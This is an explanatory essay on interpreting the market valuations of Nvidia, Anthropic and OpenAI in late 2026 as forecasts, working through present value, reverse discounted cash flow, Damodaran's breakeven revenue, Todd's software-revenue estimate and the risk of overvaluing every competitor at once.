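# Reading the market valuations of AI firms as forecasts

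## What AI firms have earned and what investors expect them to earn

A firm's market valuation is the price investors currently put on the whole firm. For an AI firm, most of that price pays for profits it has yet to make, so the valuation is a kind of forecast. People who disagree about the future of AI often mistakenly cite valuations as a measure of what AI has already done. Most of the numbers come from Nvidia, which designs the chips that many leading AI models run on, and from Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop Claude and ChatGPT.

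On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that three days later its shares were 47.5% below their record of 6 October, a loss of more than $2.5 trillion. According to *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (The Business Times, 2026), investors had lowered their expectations for future years because of circular financing (suppliers funding their own customers), a leadership crisis at Nvidia and the US midterm elections. A company's valuation can fall even as its sales double, because it depends on what investors expect the company to earn in the future.

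### Revenue, profit, market value and present value

Revenue is what customers pay a firm over a period, and profit is what remains after costs. Both measure a past period. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, of which it kept $65.3 billion as net income. Analysts often annualize revenue by multiplying a quarter by four or a month by twelve, which gives Nvidia $463 billion a year. Nvidia has never booked that much in any twelve months, as its revenue has grown quickly, from $57.0 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. The faster a firm grows, the more its annualized revenue exceeds its actual revenue over the past twelve months.

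Market capitalization, or market value, is the share price times the number of shares. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, gives 24.1 billion shares on 21 August, and *Nvidia Aktienanalyse* (2026) gives a closing price of $151.72 on 2 December, for a market value of $3.66 trillion. Nobody paid that sum, because the price comes from the small part of the shares traded on a given day and is then applied to all of them. Anthropic, for example, sold 980 million shares when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November, as Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day* reported. That was about 7% of the shares outstanding.

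What should a buyer be willing to pay for a share of future profits? The textbook answer is their present value, which is what future payments are worth today after discounting for delay and risk. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the payments to shareholders in each coming year, and r is the discount rate (the yearly return that investors require), then

PV = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

At a discount rate of 10%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 now. If the payments grow forever at a constant rate g, lower than the discount rate r, the whole series is worth C₁/(r − g), where C₁ is next year's payment. With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 6%, the firm is worth 25 times next year's payment. If the growth rate is 2% instead, the firm is worth 12.5 times next year's payment, so its value halves even though that payment is unchanged. The value also halves if growth stays at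 6% and investors start to require a return of 14% instead of 10%. A fall in value as large as Nvidia's can therefore happen without a fall in sales, and it is impossible to tell from the size of the fall alone whether investors lowered their forecasts of future payments or raised the return they require.

That sum excludes past profits, which count only to the extent that the firm still holds the money. Nvidia, for example, paid out $28.1 billion to shareholders in its latest quarter through dividends and share buybacks. A market value of several trillion dollars is therefore not a measure of how much AI has earned so far.

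### Why a firm's market value cannot be set against a country's GDP

Headlines sometimes rank Nvidia among national economies by comparing its market value with countries' gross domestic product. GDP is a flow, measured in dollars per year, while market value is a stock, measured in dollars at one moment. The ranking therefore depends on the arbitrary choice to measure GDP over a year. If statisticians reported quarterly GDP without annualizing it, each country's figure would fall to about a fourth of its size, and Nvidia would overtake many of them.

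GDP is a sum of value added, the amount by which a firm's output exceeds what it buys from others, so a fair comparison with GDP would use Nvidia's value added. Its accounts give a rough range. Operating income for the quarter, which excludes staff pay, was $77.5 billion. Adding back all operating expenses, a good part of which are pay, gives $86.7 billion. At the current rate, that is roughly $310 to $350 billion a year, less than a tenth of Nvidia's market value. Comparing its market value with a country's GDP therefore overstates Nvidia's relative size more than tenfold. A country's wealth would be the appropriate national figure to compare with market value.

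### From a user's benefit to a share price

Several steps connect a person's use of an AI model to the $151.72 an investor pays for an Nvidia share. Users pay laboratories, laboratories rent computing from cloud companies (the owners of large data centres), cloud companies buy chips, and the chip designer keeps part of the money as profit. Every step mixes realized impact, meaning what AI has already produced over some past period, with bets on the future.

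The benefit to users is the hardest part to measure, because revenue doesn't capture it directly. According to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*, which relays the Financial Times, OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom about 100 million pay. The other 1.1 billion presumably get some benefit, since they keep coming back, but it doesn't show up in subscription revenue. Revenue can also overstate the benefit. When a company buys coding assistants to find out whether they help its engineers, the AI firm earns revenue before the buyer knows whether it will benefit.

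Laboratory revenue is money that customers have already paid. Gulf News reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, much of it from customers who use its models to write software. Laboratory revenue probably tracks realized impact better than any other published figure in the chain, but it shares the weakness just mentioned, because some buyers are still trying out the product and may not renew next year.

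Laboratories then pay for computing with money from shareholders as well as users. Sky News Arabia reports that OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, including pay in the form of shares. The Paypers (2026), relaying Reuters, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October, which would be $12.5 billion a quarter. If both figures hold, OpenAI's costs were about twice its revenue, and shareholders covered roughly half of them. The cloud company books the rent as revenue whether the money came from customers or shareholders. Anthropic's operating loss was much smaller, at $567 million. But *Anthropic* (2026), from sofokleous10.gr, reports that the company also has commitments of almost $901 billion, which is thirteen years of revenue at its present rate. Much of that money will have to come from future sales.

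Realized income and expectation are easiest to confuse in the purchase of chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion is real income, since the customers took delivery and have paid or owe the money. For those customers, the same transaction is an investment in demand that they expect. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described it this way in an earlier results announcement, saying that customers were "racing to invest in AI compute" for the sake of their future growth. With its second-quarter results, Nvidia (2026) added that a single laboratory had driven the construction a year before, but several were now expanding in parallel. Young writes in *King of AI* that the laboratories' developers are in turn betting that the best models will automate much of the world's information work.

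As long as chip orders keep growing, accounting rules make the combined profits of buyers and sellers look better than the cash that has come in from outside the industry. A cloud company that pays $50 billion for chips and writes them off over five years records a cost of $10 billion a year, while Nvidia records the whole $50 billion as revenue when it delivers.

Nvidia's net income is profit it has already earned. Its market value, apart from the cash and other assets it could sell, is based on the profits investors expect, which depend on other companies' bets on AI. For today's shareholders to be right, cloud companies must keep ordering chips, which requires AI laboratories to keep renting them, and users must eventually pay much more than they do now.

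Comparing Nvidia's sales with the revenue of AI laboratories gives a crude measure of how far spending on AI runs ahead of what users pay for it. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment in its latest quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known laboratories, together took in perhaps $30 to $35 billion over about the same time; the range reflects differing reports about OpenAI. Some of the difference doesn't depend on expected growth, because other companies also run AI on Nvidia's chips, some of them to improve products that already make money, and a chip bought this autumn will work for several years. Still, sales of more than three times the two laboratories' combined revenue are hard to explain unless buyers expect much more demand.

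These revenues should not be added together. If a customer pays a laboratory $100, the laboratory pays $60 of it to a cloud company, and the cloud company spends $40 of that on chips, the three firms report $200 in total revenue, although the customer spent only $100. National statisticians avoid this double counting by adding up value added, which here is $40 for the laboratory, $20 for the cloud company and $40 for the chip designer (if it buys no inputs). However, they treat data-centre chips as investment, so the purchase counts towards GDP in the year it happens, after subtracting imports. Spending on data centres can therefore raise GDP even if the expected users never arrive. Market values overlap too. Nvidia owns a stake in Anthropic, so adding the two companies' valuations counts that stake twice.

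### How much of the benefit innovators keep

Even a price that matched future profits exactly would not measure AI's benefit to society, because profit is only the part of the benefit that the seller keeps. The economist William Nordhaus estimated the size of that part in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), whose title refers to Joseph Schumpeter's view of extra profit as the innovator's temporary reward. Nordhaus modelled an innovation as a fall in the cost of producing something. The innovator at first keeps a fraction of the saving by pricing above the new cost, but imitators erode this margin over time, and the rest of the saving goes to buyers as lower prices. He fitted the model to data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that innovators capture about 2.2% of the total gain.

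That result follows from Nordhaus's estimates that the innovator's initial share is around 7% and erodes at around 20% a year. In a simplified version of the calculation, an innovation saves $1 a year for ever and the discount rate is 9%. The present value of the saving to society as a whole is 1/0.09, or about $11.10. The innovator's part starts at 7 cents a year and shrinks by 20% a year, so its present value is 0.07/(0.09 + 0.20), or about 24 cents, which is 2.2% of the total. If the innovator's share did not erode, it would be 7% of the total.

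So a firm's benefit to society could be many times its market value. But Nordhaus's 2.2% can't be used to calculate Nvidia's benefit from its market value. Dividing $3.66 trillion by 0.022 gives about $166 trillion, which is not believable. Nordhaus estimated an average over a whole economy and half a century, and a single firm with a gross margin of 75% may keep a far larger share of the benefit it creates than the average innovator does. His figure also covers only profit beyond the ordinary return on capital, whereas a share price depends on all profit. And Nvidia has not yet earned most of the profits that its share price reflects.

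Market value is not a lower bound on a firm's benefit to society either. Investors can be wrong, in which case the profits and benefits they expected never come. They can also be right about profits that do society little good. If one chip designer takes a large market from a rival whose chips were nearly as useful, its shareholders gain the rival's profits, but users gain only the small difference in quality. A firm's products can also harm outsiders. According to Gulf News, Anthropic warns in its listing documents that advanced AI systems "could pose catastrophic or existential risks". Its share price reflects such risks only to the extent that they threaten shareholders' returns, so it excludes most of what everybody else would lose.

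### The dispute over takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI with limited economic effect to AI far beyond human ability, and people disagree about how fast it will be. Gradualists expect large and growing economic effects for years before superhuman AI. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, makes the case for this view and ties it to growth rates of world output. Christiano argues that before anyone builds a very powerful system, somebody will usually have built a slightly worse one, which should already be changing the economy because many firms are competing to sell AI systems. On the discontinuity view, superhuman AI may arrive abruptly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who debated Christiano on the subject in 2021, thinks that decisive abilities may come together quickly, and that regulation and slow adoption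 may keep earlier systems from changing the economy very much. But someone can expect the last step to be abrupt and still expect earlier systems to make a lot of money.

Nvidia's valuation, in the trillions of dollars, mostly reflects the economic impact that investors expect AI to have. Gradualists cite it as evidence that AI has already had a large impact before becoming superhuman, as they predicted, but it doesn't establish that. Even a large impact now would count against the discontinuity view only to the extent that its holders expected a small one. Nvidia's $65.3 billion of quarterly profit would be better evidence for the gradualists, and the twelvefold rise in Anthropic's revenue would be better still, because revenue measures what customers have paid. The valuation is some evidence of what people with money at stake believe is coming, but a holder of the discontinuity view can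 fairly easily accept that they believe it.

### Valuations and revenues at the start of December 2026

The three current valuations are not all of the same kind, so comparing them takes some care. Nvidia's is its share price times its shares outstanding. Anthropic's can be calculated in two ways. The Paypers put it at about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first trading day, based on outstanding shares, and at $1.8 trillion fully diluted, which also counts shares promised to employees and others but not yet issued. The price has risen since. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* reports a close of $121.04 on 3 December. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a market value of roughly $1.63 trillion at a price of $122.18 earlier that day, which implies about $1.61 trillion at the close. The fully diluted equivalent is about $2.2 trillion.

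OpenAI is not listed, so it has no share price. The $1.25 trillion figure is the valuation it has asked private investors to accept in a round that aims to raise up to $20 billion. On 6 November, Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported some success. However, Sky News Arabia, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company was struggling to close the round. Its last completed round, in March, valued it at $852 billion.

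| Firm | Valuation | Date and basis | Latest revenue | Valuation ÷ annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3.66 trillion | Close of 2 December 2026, outstanding shares | $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October ($463 billion annualized) | 7.9 |
| Anthropic | $1.61 trillion | Close of 3 December 2026, outstanding shares | $17 billion in the third quarter ($68 billion annualized) | 24 |
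| Anthropic, fully diluted | about $2.2 trillion | Same close, promised shares included | As above | 32 |
| OpenAI, lower revenue report | $1.25 trillion | Price sought in a funding round, November 2026 | $50 billion annualized (October) | 25 |
| OpenAI, higher revenue report | $1.25 trillion | As above | Nearly $70 billion annualized (late September) | 18 |

In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, citing unnamed sources, that the company was close to that figure. According to a Reuters account relayed by The Paypers, OpenAI's revenue stood at $50 billion and the company expected it to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The two reports cannot both be right about current revenue unless they measure different things. OpenAI declined to comment.

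The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's other reported numbers. According to Sky News Arabia, OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and says its annualized revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter. If annualized revenue ended that quarter at $70 billion, it began at about $41 billion, and the quarter brought in roughly $14 billion. The fourth quarter would add at least $17.5 billion, leaving under $4 billion for the first half of the year, little more than one month's revenue at the June rate. If annualized revenue was instead $50 billion in October and grew to $70 billion by December, the same calculation leaves about $10 billion for the first half, which is plausible. The report of the higher figure may have presented a projection as current revenue or used a broader definition of revenue.

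The ratios in the last column mostly reflect growth and margins. Investors pay about three times as much for a dollar of Anthropic's revenue as for a dollar of Nvidia's because Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year while Nvidia's doubled. They pay more even though Nvidia keeps 56 cents of each dollar as profit and Anthropic still runs a small operating loss. Nvidia's valuation is 14 times its annualized net income. The two laboratories don't have such a ratio yet because neither makes an operating profit.

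The ratios in this column also become outdated quickly. CNA notes that Anthropic's shares touched $73.85 on 25 November. At that price, the company was worth about 14 times its annualized revenue. Eight days later the ratio was 24, although Anthropic had not published new quarterly results in between.

Anthropic's ratio of valuation to annualized revenue barely changed between September 2025 and December 2026. In September 2025 investors valued the company at $183 billion, according to sofokleous10.gr, when its revenue was $1.4 billion a quarter, or $5.6 billion a year. That ratio was about 33, and the fully diluted ratio in December 2026 was 32 (private valuations usually include promised shares too). Valuation and revenue had both grown about twelvefold, so investors were paying no more for each dollar of sales. But a ratio of 32 on $68 billion of revenue is much harder to justify than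 a ratio of 33 on $5.6 billion, because the sales needed to justify it have to come from a market of limited size.

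## Working back from a share price to the revenue it assumes

Investors rarely publish the forecasts on which they buy a share, but anyone can look for forecasts that would justify its price. An ordinary valuation calculates a price from expected payments and a discount rate. In a reverse valuation, also called a reverse discounted cash flow, the analyst starts with the price, assumes values for all the unknowns except one, and solves for that one, which is usually revenue or its growth rate. Nvidia is the easiest AI firm to do this for, because it already makes large profits and 93% of its revenue comes from data centres.

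### Splitting the price into present profits and expected growth

The crudest version needs only two numbers besides the price. Suppose Nvidia went on earning exactly its present profit for ever and paid all of it to shareholders. The growth rate g is then zero, and the profits are worth E/r, where E is the yearly profit and r the discount rate. Whatever investors pay above that is a payment for growth:

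V = E/r + G

Here V is the market value and G is the value of expected growth. Nvidia's net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October comes to $261 billion a year, which is worth about $2.6 trillion at a discount rate of 10%.

finanzen.at's *Nvidia Lost $2.75 Trillion in 45 Days* (2026) gives the loss of market value up to 20 November. Since the shares fell by 47.5% over the same period, Nvidia must have been worth about $5.8 trillion at its record on 6 October and about $3.0 trillion at the end. Expected growth therefore made up 55% of the price in October and 14% in November. The table adds two more dates and two more discount rates.

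| Date | Market value | Annualized net income | Growth share at 8% | Growth share at 10% | Growth share at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | $5.0 trillion | $128 billion | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| 6 October 2026 | $5.8 trillion | $261 billion | 44% | 55% | 62% |
| 20 November 2026 | $3.0 trillion | $261 billion | −7% | 14% | 28% |
| 2 December 2026 | $3.66 trillion | $261 billion | 11% | 29% | 40% |

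The October row uses a quarter that hadn't ended yet. On 6 October, the latest results available to investors were for the quarter to July, when Nvidia earned $59.7 billion. Based on those results, growth made up 59% of the price. Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) described Nvidia's valuation at the time as close to its lowest in several years, presumably relative to earnings. This could be true even with a record share price because profit had doubled in a year while market value had risen by only about a sixth. Growth therefore made up less of the price than in 2025.

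If the discount rate stayed at 10% throughout, the autumn fall was entirely a fall in G, from $3.2 trillion to $0.4 trillion. Gupta's *Nvidia stock crash* reports that the shares closed 14% lower on 20 November. On the same assumption, G fell by about half that day. A rise in the discount rate would have reduced both parts of the price.

At a discount rate of 8%, Nvidia's present profits, with no growth, would be worth $3.3 trillion, more than the whole company on 20 November. An investor who was content with 8% a year could have justified that day's price by assuming that profits would shrink by about 0.6% a year for ever, or that they would hold steady for 35 years and then stop. The price implies shrinking profits at any discount rate below 8.6%, and growth at any rate above it. Nobody can observe the rate investors used, so it is hard to say whether they expected Nvidia to grow at all.

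Even the E/r part of the price is uncertain, because it depends on Nvidia keeping 56 cents of every dollar of sales for ever. If competitors halved that margin and sales stayed the same, E/r would fall to $1.3 trillion, and growth would have to account for more than half of the November price. E/r also depends on demand lasting, since nearly 40% of the $2.6 trillion comes from profits more than ten years away.

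Less obviously, a firm's present profit can depend on demand continuing to grow. Suppose a chip designer's sales have doubled every year and its chips last five years. Its customers own this year's chips, half as many from last year, a quarter as many from the year before, and so on, for a total of a little under twice this year's sales. To keep that stock constant, they need to replace about a fifth of it each year, which is less than 40% of what they buy now. If the use of AI merely stopped growing, the firm's sales would fall by more than 60%. Nvidia's sales have roughly doubled in the past year, so a good part of what the formula counts as its present profit already depends on customers expanding their data centres.

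### Damodaran's breakeven revenue

Estimating how large Nvidia has to become to justify its share price requires a model of the firm after its rapid growth ends. *Trillion Dollar Market Caps* (Damodaran, 2025) contains a simple one, published on 3 December 2025, a few weeks after Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion. Aswath Damodaran is a finance professor at New York University who first bought Nvidia shares in 2018. He solves for revenue because accounting choices affect it less than they affect profit, and because readers can compare it with the size of the whole market.

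In his model a mature firm grows at the rate g for ever, and it has to reinvest part of its profit to do so. If shareholders' capital earns a yearly return of ROE (return on equity), growth at the rate g takes up a fraction g/ROE of profit. With growth of 4% and a return on equity of 64%, that is about 6% of profit, and shareholders can have the other 94%. For a firm with revenue R and net margin m, next year's payment to shareholders is R × m × (1 + g) × (1 − g/ROE). Dividing this by r − g gives the market value, and rearranging gives the revenue that would justify it:

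R = V × (r − g) / [m × (1 + g) × (1 − g/ROE)]

Damodaran's slides for the article, *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, list his inputs for Nvidia: a discount rate of 9%, growth of 4%, a net margin of 53% and a return on equity of 64%. The discount rate is one percentage point above his estimate for the average American company, because he considers Nvidia riskier. At a market value of $5 trillion, these inputs give a breakeven revenue of $483 billion a year.

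That would be enough only if Nvidia reached it immediately. An investor who requires 9% a year and receives 2% of the market value in cash needs the other 7% from a rising share price. After five years the company has to be worth 1.07⁵, or 1.4 times, as much as before. The breakeven revenue rises in the same proportion, to $678 billion, which is triple Nvidia's annualized revenue at the time of $228 billion. With a required return of r and a cash yield of y, a wait of n years multiplies the breakeven revenue by (1 + r − y)ⁿ.

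By the time Damodaran published, Nvidia's shares had already fallen. He calculated that a market value of $4.3 trillion required about $590 billion of revenue by 2030, or growth of 26% a year. He tests whether such a breakeven revenue is impossible, implausible or improbable. It is impossible if it exceeds the total market for the firm's products, and implausible if it depends on, for example, margins out of line with the firm's costs. Nvidia's figure passed these two tests, but Damodaran thought it improbable because competition would put pressure on both growth and margins.

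Nvidia's revenue doubled over the following year, growing much faster than 26%. finanzen.at's *Buy Nvidia Now, Before Jensen Huang Testifies* (2026) reports that management expects about $130 billion in the current quarter, or $520 billion annualized. The company is therefore most of the way to the 2030 figure four years early. But its market value on 2 December 2026 was 15% lower than the $4.3 trillion that this figure was supposed to justify. Either investors now require a higher return, or they expect worse years after the good ones, and reaching a breakeven revenue is worth much less to shareholders if the firm can't sustain it.

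The table below applies the same formula to the price of 2 December 2026. It keeps Damodaran's growth rate, return on equity and cash yield, and gives the yearly revenue, in billions of dollars, that would justify $3.66 trillion. Nvidia's latest net margin is 56%.

| Discount rate | 56% margin, no wait | 56% margin, 5 years | 56% margin, 10 years | 30% margin, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 266 | 356 | 477 | 670 |
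| 9% | 333 | 467 | 654 | 877 |
| 10% | 399 | 587 | 862 | 1,103 |
| 12% | 532 | 857 | 1,381 | 1,611 |

With Damodaran's 9% required return and a five-year wait, the breakeven revenue is $467 billion a year, and Nvidia's annualized revenue is already $463 billion. On these assumptions, a buyer needs no growth in sales before the end of 2031, as long as Nvidia keeps its margin and grows with the economy afterwards. The $467 billion figure is a little too high, because a firm with no growth could pay out nearly all its profit. Nvidia's payout would then be about 7% of its market value each year instead of 2%, which would lower the breakeven revenue to about $365 billion.

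With other inputs, the implied revenue ranges from $266 billion, a large fall in sales, to $1.6 trillion, about three and a half times the present level. The figures in the 30% column are probably too low, because a firm whose margin falls that far would usually also earn a lower return on equity and have to reinvest more. Damodaran's extreme case is a company with the 5% margin of a well-run discount retailer and a 10% return on equity. It would need more than $8 trillion of revenue to be worth $5 trillion.

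### Todd's estimate of what AI software would have to earn

Nvidia's revenue is a cost to its customers, so a forecast of it also helps estimate how much users will have to pay for AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, made such a forecast in May 2024 in *The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars* (Todd, 2024). He estimated from Nvidia's market value that yearly sales of AI chips would have to pass $180 billion at the profit margins of the time, and would reach about $200 billion by 2027.

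He tried to avoid choosing a discount rate by comparing Nvidia with other companies. If investors pay twice as much for a dollar of Nvidia's earnings as for a dollar of the average firm's, and think the two are equally risky, they must expect Nvidia's earnings to roughly double relative to the average firm's. This is approximately true whatever return they require from shares in general.

Todd then added other costs to the $200 billion spent on chips. Other hardware and electricity add about 80%, bringing the total to $360 billion. The companies that rent the chips and sell AI software have labour costs of at least another 40%, so they need revenue of about $500 billion to avoid losses, or $800 billion to make normal profits. Todd also assumed that AI companies capture only about a quarter of what their users would be willing to pay, so the software would have to be worth a little over $3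 trillion to users, hence the "trillions" in his title. Because chips last only a few years, he thought the software revenue would have to arrive before 2028. He found these figures high compared with AI revenue in 2024, but low for anyone who thinks AI could start to automate a large fraction of jobs before 2030.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum objected mostly to the claim that the share price implied all this. Wayne Chang wrote that nobody can tell from a price when profits will arrive. The same market value might reflect quick growth to $180 billion by 2027 or slower growth until 2035, and a lower discount rate would justify it with less revenue. If the discount rate is unchanged, a later date also requires more revenue, but his point still holds. In the table above, the December price fits revenue of $467 billion after five years at a discount rate of 9%, or almost the same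 revenue, $477 billion, after ten years at 8%. A change of one percentage point in the discount rate therefore moves the date by five years, and nobody can measure the rate that precisely.

Another commenter, Grayden, argued that Todd could claim only that his scenario was consistent with the price. A single price can't determine the size and timing of future revenue, the margin and the discount rate all at once. Grayden added that a share price comes from the buyers and sellers who happen to trade, so it needn't match the average investor's forecast, and that current discount rates may be a poor guide if AI transforms the whole economy.

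Todd accepted much of this. He replied that he had used the price only to estimate how far profits would eventually have to rise. The dates came from a separate assumption that Nvidia's revenue would keep growing at its five-year average of about 35% a year, which he had checked roughly against analysts' forecasts. He agreed that other scenarios could fit the price and edited his introduction to make this clearer, but he thought his broad conclusion would hold under reasonable changes to the inputs. He argued that Nvidia's margin was already very high, and that if it fell, the chip market would have to be even bigger than he had estimated. He seems right about the margin, but that does little to support his dates, and a lower discount rate would still lower the revenue estimate.

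### How Todd's estimate turned out

Nvidia passed Todd's figure early. Its revenue was $215.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 and another $212 billion in the two quarters to 25 October 2026. In March, Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Huang expected at least $1 trillion of revenue through 2027 from the company's two newest generations of AI chips.

Todd may still have read the share price correctly. He was estimating what investors expected in May 2024, and they may have expected too little. Nvidia's market value passed $3 trillion later in 2024 and $5 trillion in 2025, which is consistent with its sales repeatedly being higher than investors had anticipated.

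The software half of the estimate is doing less well so far. Nvidia's annualized data-centre revenue is now $430 billion. With Todd's additions for other hardware, electricity and labour, AI software would have to bring in almost $1.1 trillion a year to cover the costs. Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualized revenue of about $120 to $140 billion. This comparison overstates the gap, because Nvidia now sells complete server systems, so its revenue already includes some of the hardware that Todd added separately, and because other companies also earn money with the chips. Even with no addition for other hardware or electricity, the required revenue would be about $600 billion.

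Customers buy chips ahead of demand, and Todd's deadline for the software revenue is still more than a year away. In 2024, a commenter on Todd's original post said it wouldn't be surprising if software revenue failed to grow enough and spending on AI chips crashed. For now, the early success of the chip forecast has made the software forecast harder to meet, because there are more chips to pay for.

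### From revenue to a number of chips

Another analyst later took the calculation one step further, from dollars to GPUs, the processors that Nvidia sells for AI. The aim was to compare Nvidia's share price with AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. For 2027 the calculation was short. Stock analysts expected Nvidia to sell about $250 billion that year. The estimate counted 92% of this as GPUs, assumed an average price of $18,000 and gave Nvidia 80% of the world market:

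$250 billion × 0.92 ÷ $18,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 16 million GPUs

This figure comes from the analysts' sales forecasts. The calculation uses the share price only for later years, when it solves for the growth in cash flow that would justify that price. The price was consistent with world production of anywhere from 15 million to 250 million GPUs in 2030, and from 30 million to 30 billion in 2035, the last of which is almost four GPUs a year for every person alive.

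The range is so wide because Nvidia could earn the same profit in two very different ways. If it keeps most of the market and its present margin, it can justify its share price by selling fairly few chips. If competitors catch up, prices collapse and Nvidia's market share falls to 20%, the world would have to buy a vast number of chips for Nvidia's shareholders to earn as much. A high share price is therefore weak evidence of how much computing power will exist.

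The analyst found AI 2027's assumptions about chip production in 2027 hard, though not quite impossible, to reconcile with Nvidia's valuation. Anyone who believed the scenario should have thought the shares were cheap. But the two forecasts use different units. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on computing power, uses H100-equivalents. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that cost about $25,000. A newer chip that runs several times as fast counts as several H100s, so 16 million GPUs could amount to many more H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips now total more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

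The sales forecast behind the 16 million has turned out too low. Nvidia's annualized revenue is already $463 billion, before 2027 has begun, which would mean about 30 million GPUs a year if the other inputs were unchanged. The true number may well be smaller, because newer chips may sell for more than $18,000 each. Anyone who bought the shares because they found AI 2027 convincing was right, at least about revenue, to think that other investors expected too little.

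All of these estimates, including Damodaran's and Todd's, treat the price as if it came from one central forecast, but investors may be averaging over very different futures. Suppose they see a 95% chance that Nvidia is worth $1.5 trillion and a 5% chance that AI becomes so important that Nvidia is worth $45 trillion. The average is about $3.7 trillion, close to Nvidia's market value on 2 December. Working back from that value would produce a moderate revenue forecast that none of these investors believes.

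### When every firm's price assumes that it wins

The calculations so far take one firm at a time, but revenue targets that are plausible for each firm in an industry can be impossible for all of them together. Damodaran calls this the big market delusion and has described earlier cases in internet, cannabis and online advertising shares. In late 2025 he applied it to the developers of large language models. Investors then valued OpenAI at $500 billion, Anthropic at $350 billion and xAI at $230 billion. He put the total, including models owned by larger technology companies, at $1.5 trillion or more, against combined revenue of less than $100 billion. He expected one or two of these developers to succeed but thought the group as a whole was overpriced. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI alone are together valued at about $2.9 trillion, although their revenue has also grown several times over.

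Adding up valuations doesn't by itself show that anyone has made a mistake. Suppose three laboratories are competing for a market that will be worth $3 trillion to whichever one wins it. If each has a one-in-three chance, each is worth $1 trillion today, and the total is correct even though two will fail. But if each laboratory's shareholders put its chance at 60%, they value each one at $1.8 trillion and the three together at $5.4 trillion. No group's estimate is absurd on its own, but the three probabilities add up to 180%. This can easily happen, because the people who buy a company's shares tend to be those who think most highly of it.

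Suppliers and their customers can also be overvalued together. An investor who buys shares in Nvidia expecting its margins to stay high, and in an AI laboratory expecting its margins to become high, is assuming that users will pay enough to support both margins.

In October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Joseph Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI's productivity gains across the US economy would bring owners of capital extra revenue with a present value of $8 trillion. They considered anything from $5 trillion to $19 trillion plausible. They were defending spending on AI, which they said was still below 1% of US GDP, compared with 2% to 5% in earlier technology booms.

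A month later, two other Goldman analysts, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, compared that estimate with share prices. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*, reports that companies involved in AI had gained more than $19 trillion in value since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which is at the top of the plausible range. Chip companies and private AI laboratories, whose gains are the easiest to attribute to AI, had alone gained more than the central estimate of $8 trillion.

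Wilson and Chang warned of two errors. In the fallacy of aggregation, investors see how fast a single company's earnings can grow and expect the same of every potential winner. In the fallacy of extrapolation, they treat a temporary rise in profits as permanent, although competition usually wears it away. Someone who calculates E/r from Nvidia's best quarter so far and calls the result secure makes the second error. The analysts noted that investors had overpaid in the booms of the 1920s and 1990s even though the innovations were real. But they didn't call the November 2025 market a bubble, and they considered it normal for share prices to rise well before profits do.

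The comparison between $19 trillion and $8 trillion is rough, and correcting its flaws might bring the two numbers closer together or push them further apart. The $8 trillion covers only the United States, while Nvidia and the large cloud companies sell all over the world, so the amount available to them could be larger. But the $8 trillion also includes gains that will go to the owners of every business that uses AI, such as banks and retailers, and the AI companies will capture only part of it. Some of the $19 trillion probably has nothing to do with AI, since the cloud companies have large older businesses whose value also rose.

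Briggs's conclusion can hold even if investors as a group paid too much. Spending a few hundred billion dollars a year on data centres may well be worthwhile if the benefits have a present value of $8 trillion. But shareholders who paid an extra $19 trillion for the companies involved need much larger benefits. On Goldman's figures, they would break even only if AI's benefit to the economy were about the largest the bank considered plausible.

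## Reading the valuations of AI laboratories

Goldman's $19 trillion included the gains of private AI laboratories, which had no market price in November 2025. Their valuations came from negotiations with a few investors, held every few months. Any error in such a valuation carries over into a reverse valuation that starts from it. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, which provides a way to check these figures.

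### From a funding round to a valuation

A private laboratory can raise money by selling new shares to investors. The post-money valuation, which is usually the figure in the headlines, is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares, old and new. The pre-money valuation is the post-money valuation minus the money raised.

Suppose a laboratory has 900 million shares and sells another 100 million at $10 each. It raises $1 billion, its pre-money valuation is $9 billion and its post-money valuation is $10 billion. Both valuations price the 900 million old shares at $10, although nobody has offered to buy any of them at that price. If the price in the previous round was $5, the $1 billion sale has raised the paper value of the old shares by $4.5 billion.

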